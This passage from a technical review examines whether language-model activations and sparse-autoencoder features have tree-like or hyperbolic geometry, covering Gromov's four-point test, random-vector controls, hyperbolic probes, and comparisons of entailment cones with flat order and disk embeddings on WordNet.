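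Other theories use different arguments to derive similar geometry, also from the data and the training objective. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on classifiers, whose training spreads categories out towards the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). It also reviews extensions of that work that treat next-token prediction as a kind of classification.

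### What the statistical explanation implies

On this account, the structure in the vectors is real. Words that are close in WordNet occur together more often, and training any model to predict text favors learning this pattern. But the same geometry appears in word2vec, which is only a table of vectors, with no further computation that could use it. Finding the geometry in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model infers "animal" from "dog".

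Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results show that word statistics are enough to produce this organisation, but leave open whether function also plays a part. A model could acquire it from word statistics and then depend on it heavily.

Co-occurrence is symmetric ($M_{ij} = M_{ji}$), so it can't determine which feature's entailment cone should contain the other. In the theory, expected co-occurrence depends only on the number of links between two words. If "poodle" and "beagle" both sit directly under "dog", "poodle" is two links from both "beagle" and "animal", so the expected co-occurrence is the same for both pairs. Park and colleagues' tests took the direction from WordNet, which determined which concept's set of words contained the other's. Cones also need information about direction that the angles don't provide,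 such as which feature fires on the larger set of tokens.

The best evidence that a model relies on the link between a parent and a child concept in an SAE is still Chanin and colleagues' spelling case, in which the model evidently used the "starts with S" component inside the "short" feature to name the first letter. An equivalent test for meaning would delete the "animal" component from the activations on "poodle", then ask about the category (whether a poodle breathes) and the breed (whether its coat is curly). If the model relies on the hierarchy, the deletion should worsen answers about the category much more than answers about the breed. Deleting other components with equal variance would show whether the effect is specific to "animal".

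## Evidence that the distances between activations are tree-like

Other studies measure distances instead of directions, to test whether a language model's vectors are spaced like the nodes of a tree. If they are, a Poincaré ball could reproduce the distances with little distortion, which would be a reason to prefer it to flat space. These studies all use token vectors, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for sparse autoencoder features.

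### The four-point test

The mathematician Mikhail Gromov devised a test that needs only distances. There are three ways to divide four points $a, b, c, d$ into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

$$d(a,b) + d(c,d) \qquad d(a,c) + d(b,d) \qquad d(a,d) + d(b,c)$$

Call the smallest sum $S$, the middle one $M$ and the largest $L$. The Gromov hyperbolicity of the four points is half the gap between the two largest:

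$$\delta = \frac{L - M}{2}$$

For example, take a tree in which "poodle" and "beagle" are under "dog", "pony" and "bronco" are under "horse", and "dog" and "horse" are under "animal". The two dogs are 2 links apart, as are the two horses, and each dog is 4 links from each horse. The sums are 4, 8 and 8, so $\delta$ is 0.

The same is true of any four points in any tree. The two larger sums are equal because each includes the four outer branches once and the path between the two pairs twice. The smallest sum leaves out that inner path, so the path's length is $(M - S)/2$. In this example the length is 2, because the path consists of the links from "dog" to "animal" and from "animal" to "horse".

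The distances between the corners of a unit square do not fit a tree. The diagonals have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, and $\delta$ is about 0.41.

Activations can form a square when concepts have two parents. For example, "poodle" and "beagle" are dogs, "pony" and "bronco" are horses, and each pair has one word starting with P and one starting with B. Suppose each activation is the sum of one direction for the kind of animal and one for the first letter, and these directions are all perpendicular and equally long. The four activations then form a square, with "poodle" and "bronco" at opposite corners. The concepts form a regular DAG, but their activations score as far from a tree on the test.

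### Dividing by the largest distance

Doubling the side length of a square doubles its $\delta$. Flat space contains squares of every size, so $\delta$ has no upper limit there, and *From Trees to Continuous Embeddings and Back* (2020) gives flat space as an example of a space that is not hyperbolic. In the hyperbolic plane, $\delta$ never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however far apart the points are.

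Any finite set of activations has a finite $\delta$, so researchers compare $\delta$ with the largest distance $D$ in the set. Some report $\delta/D$, while others report $2\delta/D$, as *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2019) does for images.

The triangle inequality limits $\delta/D$ to 0.5 for distances of any kind. For ordinary straight-line distances, the limit is lower. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two distances that make up the largest sum. Ptolemy's inequality, a classical result about four points in flat space, implies that $uv \leq M^2/2$. If $u$ and $v$ both equal $D$, then $M$ is at least $\sqrt{2}\,D$, and therefore

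$$\frac{\delta}{D} \leq \frac{2 - \sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.29$$

Unequal $u$ and $v$ give smaller values, so the square is the worst case. For straight-line distances, $2\delta/D$ is therefore at most 0.59 whatever the data, well below the value of 1 that *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* interprets as complete non-hyperbolicity.

A single outlier can also make $\delta/D$ misleadingly small. Adding a fifth point 100 units above the centre of the unit square leaves $\delta$ at 0.41 but reduces $\delta/D$ from 0.29 to 0.004.

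### Points that are equally far apart

If four points are all at distance 1 from each other, the three sums are all 2 and $\delta$ is 0. The points fit a tree, but the tree is a star, with four equal branches that meet at a centre and no groups or intermediate levels. A low $\delta$ therefore does not imply a useful hierarchy.

Random vectors in many dimensions come close to this case because they have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (2024) warns that the measured $\delta$ of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution tends to 0 as the number of dimensions grows, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the points came from a hyperbolic space.

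A rough calculation shows how small the values get. If each of $n$ coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance is $\sqrt{2n}$. About half of each sum's variance comes from the lengths of the four vectors, which affect all three sums equally. The other half differs between the sums and has a standard deviation of about 1, whatever $n$ is. On average, $\delta$ is then about 0.42, and relative to the typical distance it is

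$$\frac{0.42}{\sqrt{2n}} \approx \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models, this is about 0.005.

A real hierarchy can score worse than random vectors. Suppose "animal", "dog", "poodle" and "toy poodle" have the activations $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$, $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{t}$, where the steps $\mathbf{d}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The three sums of distances are 2, 2.73 and 2.83, so $\delta/D$ is about 0.028, six times the value for random vectors. With squared distances, $\delta/D$ would be exactly 0, because the squared distance between two of these activations equals the number of links between them in the hierarchy.

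*Symmetry in Data Mining and Analysis* (2008) interprets the behaviour of random points differently, concluding that high-dimensional data have "inherent hierarchical structure". The distances do become nearly ultrametric: the two longest sides of every triangle are nearly equal, as they would be exactly for leaves at the same depth of a tree.

But *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit* shows that triangles can meet this condition in two ways. In a single uniform cloud of points, the triangles become equilateral. If the points form two clusters, more and more triangles have two long equal sides and a short base, and only these triangles reflect grouping.

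The four-point test can make the same distinction if it also uses the smallest sum. One suitable ratio is

$$R = \frac{L - M}{L - S}$$

| Four points | Sums | $\delta/D$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs and two horses in the tree | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Corners of a unit square | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.29 | 1 |
| All at distance 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined |
| Random vectors, 4,096 dimensions | nearly equal | about 0.005 | 0.5 on average |

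None of the studies below reports such a ratio.

### Token embeddings

In *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024), Menglin Yang and colleagues applied the test to token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. They treated the tokens of each prompt as a set of points and averaged $2\delta/D$ over the prompts in four collections of arithmetic problems. The averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B, with two older LLaMA models in between. Activations at the final layer were less tree-like, at 0.22 to 0.31 for Gemma-7B and about 0.17 for Gemma3-4B.

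For comparison, they give values of 0 for a tree, 0.62 for a random graph and 0.99 for a sphere. They conclude that the embeddings have a strong tree-like structure. Patil and colleagues cite the result in their survey as "compelling empirical evidence" that hyperbolic geometry suits language models.

The reference values are not a fair comparison because they are computed from shortest paths through a graph or along the surface of a sphere. Those values can reach 1, whereas values computed from the embeddings' straight-line distances cannot exceed 0.59. The researchers used a small neural network to embed graphs of known hyperbolicity in flat space, and the hyperbolicity values before and after embedding were positively correlated. This supports using the measure to rank data sets, but it does not show what value to expect from data with no hierarchy.

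They did not test random or shuffled vectors of the same dimension, but the calculation above gives a rough idea of the result. They describe taking the largest $\delta$ among 1,000 sampled sets of four points, which would make $2\delta/D$ about 0.04 for Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Random vectors would then look more tree-like than any of the real embeddings. In roughly 400 to 1,900 dimensions, random vectors would give values from 0.06 to 0.12. Real embeddings do not vary equally in all their dimensions, so they could have similarly low values without any hierarchy.

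The lengths of the embeddings provide separate evidence about generality. In LLaMA3-8B, the average length was 0.35 for function words such as "to" and "that", 0.50 for general nouns such as "animal" and "fruit", and 0.57 for specific words such as "dog" and "apple". Entailment cones require general items to be closer to the centre, as they are here. But the general nouns were three times as frequent as the specific words in the arithmetic problems, so frequency might explain the difference. In LLaMA-13B, the general nouns and specific words had almost the same length (1.49 and 1.50).

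### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Zhichao Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to every layer of ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 2,748 prompts from four benchmarks: MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four activations from all the prompt's tokens, estimated $\delta$, and divided it by the largest distance. They do not state whether the estimate is the largest or the average of the 2,000 values.

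These are some of their medians, where lower values should mean more tree-like distances:

| Model | Layer | MATH500 | HumanEval | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | embedding | 0.860 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | middle | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | final | 0.549 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | final | 0.476 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.471 |
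| Qwen2.5-7B, coder | final | 0.474 | 0.438 | 0.484 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | final | 0.600 | 0.694 | 0.644 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | final | 0.418 | 0.448 | 0.445 | 0.405 |

The most consistent pattern was that the final layer had a lower median than the middle layers, for every model and benchmark. The researchers suggest that middle layers have to represent word identity, syntax and context at once, which cannot all fit one tree, while the final layers keep mainly what the model needs to predict the next token. They note that their measurements do not establish this cause.

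Model size made little difference: going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters changed the pooled final-layer median by −0.029 for the base models and +0.035 for the mathematics models. Specialisation made a larger difference, though not always in the expected direction. The coder model had a much lower value than the base model on programming prompts, but the mathematics model had a higher value than the base model on mathematics prompts.

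The coder result also held when the models wrote code themselves. On 50 HumanEval prompts, the coder model's value was lower than the base model's for all 50 prompts and 45 of the 50 generated programs. The difference for the generated code remained when the researchers used cosine distance or rescaled the activations to equal length.

The reported numbers cannot come from the formula in the paper. The formula divides $\delta$ by the largest straight-line distance, so no value can exceed 0.29, but every median in the table does. The middle-layer values near 1 exceed even the limit of 0.5 that holds for any kind of distance. Doubling $\delta$ would raise the limit for straight-line distances only to 0.59, which is still below those values. The reported numbers are therefore not comparable with those from other studies.

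Even the direction of the layer pattern is uncertain, because it is unclear whether lower scores mean more tree-like distances. Many language models give the first token of a prompt an exceptionally long activation in their middle layers. With the printed formula, such an outlier would push the score towards 0, but the paper reports values near 1. The differences in scores between models may well reflect real differences in their activations.

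Zhichao Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to tokenisation, prompt templates, sampling and the choice of distance, and that a low value does not prove that a model stores a tree. They mention a control with randomly initialised weights, for one architecture and two benchmarks, but give no figures. Such a control tests whether training affects the score, but not whether the score reflects a hierarchy. They did not compare the activations with random or shuffled vectors.

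### Probes that map into the Poincaré ball

Another approach is to train a probe that maps activations into hyperbolic space and test whether it recovers a known tree better than a probe that maps them into flat space. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. BERT is an early language model from Google that gives each word a context-dependent vector. The trees were the grammatical structures of sentences, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. The probe used two linear maps and a 64-dimensional ball, and was trained to make the squared hyperbolic distance between two words match the number of links between them.

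The table shows the percentage of links that each probe recovered:

| Vectors | Flat probe | Poincaré probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Vectors with only word positions | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The first two rows are controls. A probe that could construct grammatical trees by itself would also do well on vectors that contain no grammar. With a small recurrent network in front of it, the Poincaré probe recovered 74.1% of the links from the word vectors without context, so the combination had learned to parse. The plain Poincaré probe did no better than the flat one on the controls, which makes its gain of about four points on BERT more credible. The controls rule out much the same explanation as random vectors of the same dimension would.

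Chen and colleagues still say they cannot conclude that BERT's representation of grammar is hyperbolic. The Poincaré probe also applies a nonlinear function that the flat probe lacks, and this might account for some of the gain. Grammatical trees differ from hierarchies of concepts, since "dog" may depend on "barked" in a sentence without being a kind of barking.

A workshop paper by Raj, *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (2026), compares the two kinds of probe on newer models. These are the experiments mentioned earlier, in which small probes map activations on logic problems into a 5-dimensional ball. The probes had to predict how many steps apart two points in a chain of reasoning were. According to the accompanying post, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, the rank correlations at the last layer measured were:

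| Model | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 |

The large difference appears only in the late layers of the DeepSeek model. From layer 8 to layer 21 of that model, the flat probe's correlation was also about 0.97, and in the Qwen model it did not deteriorate at any layer.

Raj argues that the hyperbolic advantage must come from the activations, because a chain fits into either space without distortion. But a chain has no branches, so hyperbolic space's extra room for branching cannot explain the advantage either. More likely, the advantage arises because mapping vectors into the ball compresses long ones. Between layers 25 and 27 of the DeepSeek model, the variance of the activation lengths more than tripled, which could well disrupt a flat probe. Applying the same compression to the flat probe's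 inputs would test this explanation. The post reports no results for random or shuffled vectors.

### Running the test on features

Passing the four-point test on the distances between an SAE's decoder directions is weak evidence of a hierarchy. Without absorption, these directions can be perpendicular even for a parent and its child. Perpendicular unit vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so if all the directions were perpendicular, $\delta$ would be 0 with or without a hierarchy. In real dictionaries, even features with perfect coverage have nearly perpendicular decoder directions. Measuring distance by how rarely two features fire together has the same problem, because most pairs never fire together and would all be at the maximum distance.

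The average activation over the tokens on which a feature fires may be a better choice than the feature's decoder direction. For "poodle", this average includes what poodles share with other dogs and other animals, even if the decoder direction does not. If each level of the tree adds a perpendicular step, as in Park and colleagues' theory, squared distances between these averages should approximate distances in the tree.

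Four features drawn at random will nearly always be unrelated, so the sample has to come from known families. One possible procedure is:

1. Fix the distance measure in advance. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found that raw Euclidean distances between prompts generally grow with depth, so layers also need a common scale.
2. Choose two siblings under one parent and two under another, such as "poodle", "beagle", "pony" and "bronco". Leave out near-duplicates and features whose average activation is exceptionally long.
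3. Record all three sums for each set of four, and report the median and spread of $\delta/D$ and $R$. The largest $\delta$ is a poor summary because it tends to grow with the number of sets sampled.
4. Check whether the smallest sum pairs the siblings with each other. This would happen a third of the time by chance.
5. Repeat the measurements on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, and on the real vectors with the family labels shuffled. The first control accounts for how many dimensions the activations really use, and the second for the rest of their geometry.

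The fourth step is the most informative, because it tests whether the tree implied by the distances matches the expected one. A success rate well above a third would show that siblings are grouped together, and sets such as "poodle", "pony", "pine" and "oak" would test the next level up. This step would still not show which features are parents, because distances are symmetric.

Cones can represent a hierarchy in which features have several parents, but a tree cannot. For example, "poodle", "beagle", "pony" and "bronco" could form a square if the model represents their first letters as strongly as whether they name dogs or horses, and $R$ would then be close to 1. Repeating the test on words with four different first letters would show whether spelling caused the high value.

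## Whether cones do better than flat representations

Cones in hyperbolic space have three attractive properties. Containment is asymmetric, so unlike cosine similarity, it can distinguish parent from child. It is also transitive, so the direct parent-child links imply all the more distant ones. Finally, hyperbolic space has room for a large tree in very few dimensions. Only the third property depends on curvature. Order embeddings have the first two in flat space, and so do box embeddings, in which the box for a general concept contains the boxes for its special cases.

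### The WordNet experiment

The main evidence for cones is the comparison in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, which also tests the flat cones mentioned earlier. Their half-aperture is

$$\psi(x) = \arcsin\frac{K}{\|x\|}$$

The test for flat cones is still whether the exterior angle is at most $\psi(x)$, but the shortest paths are straight lines. For the six pairs in the earlier worked example, flat cones with $K = 0.1$ give the same results as hyperbolic ones, although "pine" falls outside the "animal" cone by only 0.2°.

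As in the earlier results for hyperbolic cones, Ganea and colleagues trained every method on all the immediate links between WordNet nouns and on up to half of the 578,477 implied links. The test set contained another 5% of the implied links, about 28,900. For each of these, it also contained ten false pairs, five with a random parent and five with a random child.

The other competitors were order embeddings, Poincaré embeddings and a flat counterpart of Poincaré embeddings. The last two learn from distances alone and use a score based on norms to decide which word is more general. These are the F1 scores, in percent, by the share of implied links in training:

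| Dimensions, implied links | Flat distance embeddings | Poincaré embeddings | Order embeddings | Flat cones | Hyperbolic cones | Gain over flat cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0% | 26.8 | 29.4 | 34.4 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| 5, 10% | 71.3 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 80.1 | 10.4 |
| 5, 25% | 73.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 11.0 |
| 5, 50% | 72.8 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 77.4 | 92.8 | 15.4 |
| 10, 0% | 29.4 | 28.9 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 32.2 | 0.9 |
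| 10, 10% | 75.4 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 85.9 | 4.4 |
| 10, 25% | 78.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 6.5 |
| 10, 50% | 78.1 | 85.3 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 94.4 | 12.8 |

Hyperbolic cones score highest in every row except the two where training includes no implied links, in which order embeddings lead by 5 and 11 points. When training includes some implied links, hyperbolic cones beat flat cones by 4.4 to 15.4 points, and the gain is smaller in ten dimensions than in five. Reruns by Suzuki and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues came within about three points of the original cone scores.

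It is less clear that curvature produced the gain. In ten dimensions, the flat cones did worse when trained with 50% of the implied links than with 25%. More correct links should not hurt, so training probably failed to find good positions that were available. Ganea and colleagues started each kind of cone from distance embeddings in its own space, but they report that flat cones started from the Poincaré embeddings "perform on par with the hyperbolic cones". They give no figures and call this starting point mathematically unjustified, because points of the ball are not points of flat space. But training can start from any coordinates, so the reported result suggests that much of the gain comes from the starting positions.

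The test also barely measures whether a method can tell parent from child. Its false pairs are random, so a true pair with parent and child swapped appears only by chance. A method can therefore score well just by detecting that two words are related, which is presumably how flat distance embeddings reached 78%.

### The same order in other coordinates

Suzuki and colleagues prove that hyperbolic cones encode the same order as nested disks on a sphere. The idea is visible in the shadows that cones cast on the edge of the ball. A child on the side of its parent's cone shares that side all the way to the edge, so its shadow touches the border of the parent's shadow from within. A child further inside the cone has a shadow further inside the parent's. Each shadow is a disk on the sphere, centred on the direction of $x$, with the angular radius

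$$r(x) = \arcsin\left(\frac{1 + \|x\|^2}{2\|x\|}\sin\theta_0\right) - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_0 = \arctan 2K$$

If $\theta$ is the angle between the directions of $x$ and $y$, then $y$ lies in the cone of $x$ exactly when

$$\theta \leq r(x) - r(y)$$

In the worked example, the radii are 9.6° for "animal", 1.5° for "dog" and 0.06° for "poodle". "Dog" is 5° from "animal", less than the 8.0° difference between their radii, so it lies in the cone of "animal". "Pine" has the same radius as "dog" but is 10° from "animal", so it lies outside the cone. This rule does not require hyperbolic distance.

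The argument also applies to flat cones, though Suzuki and colleagues do not discuss them. A flat cone's sides also coincide with its parent's in the limiting case, and the radius of its shadow is $\psi$. Moving each point to the norm $K/\sin r$ while keeping its direction therefore turns any arrangement of hyperbolic cones into an arrangement of flat cones with the same containments. So flat cones can express everything that hyperbolic cones can, in the same number of dimensions.

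The coordinates are larger in flat space. With $K = 0.1$, the norms of "animal", "dog" and "poodle" go from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the ball to 0.6, 3.7 and 90 in flat space. Gradient descent with small steps would take a very long time to move a point that far, which may be why the flat cones did badly from their own starting positions.

A second equivalence comes from the best design in Yu and colleagues' *Shadow Cones*. It uses the half-space model, another map of hyperbolic space, in which each point has a horizontal position and a height $h$ above a floor. Light falls straight down, each concept is a ball of hyperbolic radius $r$, and $y$ is a special case of $x$ if the shadow of $x$ covers the whole ball of $y$. With curvature −1, this works out as

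$$\text{horizontal distance} \leq h_x \sinh r - h_y \sinh r$$

This is the condition for one ordinary disk to contain another, where each disk has radius $h \sinh r$. The hyperbolic design therefore gives the same order as nested disks in flat space.

Suzuki and colleagues also trained disks directly, so several pairs of methods share an order and differ only in coordinates, starting positions and loss. The scores are for WordNet in five dimensions:

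| Order | Trained as | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks on a sphere | flat cones (Ganea) | 28.5 | 69.7 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Disks on a sphere | hyperbolic cones (Ganea) | 29.2 | 80.1 | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| Disks on a sphere | disks (Suzuki) | 37.5 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 93.4 |
| Disks in flat space | disks (Suzuki) | 35.6 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Disks in flat space | half-space cones (Yu) | 45.2 | 87.8 | 94.2 | 96.4 |

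The papers may count dimensions differently and did not use identical data, so small differences mean little, but the gap of about 50 points between the last two rows is large enough to matter. Flat space can represent the best arrangement in the table, but training directly in flat coordinates produced a much worse one.

This is a good argument for cones despite the equivalence theorem. Hyperbolic coordinates work like a logarithmic scale, on which a disk a thousand times smaller is only a few steps further out. This appears to make good arrangements much easier to find. The training loss also matters. Suzuki and colleagues found that their spherical disks did slightly better than cones, which they attribute to a loss that keeps pushing false children out after they have entered the disk. Like Ganea and colleagues, they initialized the disks from Poincaré embeddings.

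Hyperbolic cones do worse when features have many ancestors. Suzuki and colleagues reversed every link in WordNet, so that each item had few descendants and could have thousands of ancestors. With half of the implied links in training, the reversal lowered the hyperbolic cones' score from 92.8% to 75.7% in five dimensions, and using ten dimensions didn't improve it. Spherical disks scored 84.9% on the reversed links in five dimensions and 90.1% in ten.

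Cones can represent the reverse of any order they can represent, because subtracting every shadow's radius from the same constant reverses all the containments. But they have trouble here because the reversed items need large shadows that differ only slightly, and the ball magnifies differences between small shadows near its edge, not between large ones near the hole. A dictionary in which features have several unrelated parents may cause a milder form of the same problem.

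### Whether a dictionary needs the extra room

The third advantage of cones, room in few dimensions, matters less if dimensions are plentiful. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated Nickel and Kiela's comparison using the released code. They measured how highly each word's true links ranked when they sorted the other words by distance. The scores are mean average precision in percent, where 100 would put every true link first:

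| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Poincaré ball | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

Bansal and Benton reran Nickel and Kiela's comparison and found that flat embeddings do very poorly in ten dimensions, match Poincaré embeddings in fifty, and beat them from a hundred. This overturns part of the original result. Nickel and Kiela reported an average rank of 1,157 for true links in a 200-dimensional flat space, where a lower rank is better. Bansal and Benton got 1.5, compared with the 4.9 they measured in the Poincaré ball. They could reproduce the poor figure by forcing the flat vectors to stay inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that flat space does not need. Nickel and Kiela confirmed that some form of regularization had hurt their flat baseline. The rerun used symmetric distances and links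 seen in training, so it tests whether each space has enough room to fit the hierarchy, but not whether the embeddings can distinguish parents from children or predict new links.

Regions in flat space can represent which feature is the parent and which is the child. Boratko, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Capacity and Bias of Learned Geometric Embeddings for Directed Graphs* that boxes can represent any directed acyclic graph, given enough dimensions. The number of dimensions their proof requires grows with the largest number of links at any one node and with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In their experiments, geometric methods such as cones and hyperbolic embeddings outperformed ordinary vectors mainly in low dimensions. Hyperbolic embeddings based on distance did particularly well on trees but struggled with transitivity.

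A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and so does every decoder direction in an SAE, so storing 50 extra numbers per feature instead of five would add little. The Poincaré ball's ability to fit a hierarchy into few dimensions is therefore a weak argument for using it with a frozen dictionary, unless someone wants to draw the hierarchy or has so few known parent-child links that using fewer coordinates helps prevent overfitting.

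An even simpler alternative is to store the list of links itself. WordNet's 82,650 immediate links take 165,300 numbers to store, two for each link, while cones in five dimensions take 410,570. The list is exact, records the direction of each link and allows any number of parents, and every implied link can be found by following chains. For links that are already known, cones take more space and are less accurate. They are worth using only if they predict links that the list lacks, or give a training procedure something it can adjust gradually.

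Models that can use curvature do not always use it. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* measured how far released image-and-caption models depart from flat geometry. Even at the largest distance from the centre found for images, the distortion was only 2.2%. Training can reduce the cone loss by flattening the space, because lower curvature widens every cone. However, the curvature kept falling after the researchers removed the cone loss, so the loss was not the only cause.

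### Hyperbolic prototypes for paintings

Flo and Grossmann (2026), in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, compared hyperbolic and flat space in 2 to 64 dimensions, with nearly everything else held fixed. They used 81,446 paintings in 27 styles. A small network turned the output of CLIP, a frozen image model, into a point for each painting, and each style had its own learned point, called a prototype. The probability of a style fell exponentially with the distance between the painting's point and the style's prototype. An added penalty pulled the distances between prototypes towards the distances between styles in a hand-built tree of art history.

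The table gives the most accurate configuration of each kind. Sibling and cousin recall measure how well a painting's five nearest neighbours recover related styles.

| | Flat | Hyperbolic | Raw CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles identified correctly | 65.9% | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| Sibling recall | 13.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Cousin recall | 24.9% | 29.6% | 27.7% |
| Rank correlation with tree distances | 0.35 | 0.24 | – |

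Flat prototypes did better on the task itself, and hyperbolic ones kept related styles closer together. Neither was better at matching the overall shape of the tree. The difference in the last row disappeared across the full set of runs (p = 0.68), and when the reference trees were built from image features, which space did better depended on the image model used. A much stronger tree penalty raised the correlation to about 0.7 in both spaces but cut accuracy to 46.9% in flat space and 37.4% in hyperbolic space. Curvature therefore did not reduce the accuracy lost in fitting the tree, although that was the reason for expecting it to help.

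The local advantage is also less certain than the reported average suggests. Flo and Grossmann report an average gain of 8.7 points in sibling recall across dimensions, but their scores for individual dimensions show a gain of about 5 points at most. In two-dimensional space, where hyperbolic geometry should help most, flat prototypes scored higher (22.1% against about 19%). The average also uses the best of four curvatures for each hyperbolic run, while there was no equivalent selection for the flat runs. Because the model compares distances, it tests whether the extra room in hyperbolic space helps but doesn't test cones.

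### Perpendicular steps do not fit in cones

Cones might still suit language models if the models' own vectors were arranged like cones. This can be checked under Park and colleagues' theory, in which the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. The calculation below is not from a published source. It assumes that the vector for "animal" has length 1 and that each further level adds a step of length 1, perpendicular to everything before it, so the vectors are $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$, $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{p}$ and so on. Real decoder directions need not follow this pattern.

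In flat space, the outward axis at "animal" points along $\mathbf{a}$ and the step to "dog" runs along $\mathbf{d}$, so the exterior angle is 90°. The same holds for every link, whatever its length. A cone's half-aperture reaches 90° only at the edge of the hole. With $K = 1$, "animal" would sit on that edge and "dog" would lie exactly on the side of its cone. But "dog" has norm $\sqrt{2}$, so its half-aperture would be only 45° and "poodle" would fall outside its cone. No choice of $K$ satisfies both links.

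Moving the points into the Poincaré ball allows new depths. Suppose that each vector keeps its direction, and that training may choose any depth for it. The angles between successive directions are then fixed:

| Link | Angle | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| animal → dog | 45.0° | 45.0° |
| dog → poodle | 35.3° | 80.3° |
| poodle → toy poodle | 30.0° | 110.3° |

The disk rule requires each angle to be no larger than the drop in shadow radius from parent to child. Along a chain, these drops add up to at most the radius of the first shadow. The widest shadow, at the edge of the hole, has a radius of $90° - \arctan 2K$, or about 78.7° for $K = 0.1$. The first two links together need 80.3°, so no choice of depths can satisfy both. A $K$ below about 0.086 would allow both, but the third link fails for every $K$ because no shadow has a radius above 90°.

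Shorter steps delay the failure but don't prevent it, because the angles shrink so slowly along the chain that their total grows without limit. If each step is half as long as the vector for "animal", three links fit, but not four. Vectors of this kind therefore need a learned map that changes their directions before they can fit in the cones. Luo and colleagues' relative-depth cones can keep the original directions because they don't limit the total angle, but with $\beta = 0.12$ the 45° from "animal" to "dog" would require 6.5 units of depth.

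These vectors fit order embeddings almost unchanged. With the steps as coordinate axes, "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (1, 1, 0) and "poodle" is (1, 1, 1), so each of a child's coordinates is at least as large as its parent's. A second parent, such as "starts with P", only adds another coordinate. Any two regions in an order embedding overlap somewhere, but this weakness does little harm if no actual feature lies in the overlap. The steps are hard to find, however, because absorption mixes them together in the decoder directions. Muchane and colleagues used a flat representation, basing their hierarchical SAE on Park and colleagues' geometry.

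### Concept cones are something else

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use a similar term for an unrelated object. Their concept cone belongs to a whole dictionary. It contains every vector that the dictionary's directions can produce with non-negative strengths:

$$C_D = \Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{d}_i \;:\; \alpha_i \geq 0\Big\}$$

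An entailment cone has its tip at one feature and contains that feature's special cases. A concept cone has its tip at the origin and contains the directions of all the features, both general and specific, so it does not represent which feature is the parent of which. Rocchi and colleagues use concept cones to compare dictionaries of vision models, by testing whether a few SAE features can be combined to give a concept that people have labelled.

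Absorption narrows a dictionary's concept cone. The directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ can produce $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$, but $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ cannot produce $\mathbf{d}$ without a negative strength. This narrowing might help to detect absorption, but it would not repair the hierarchy.

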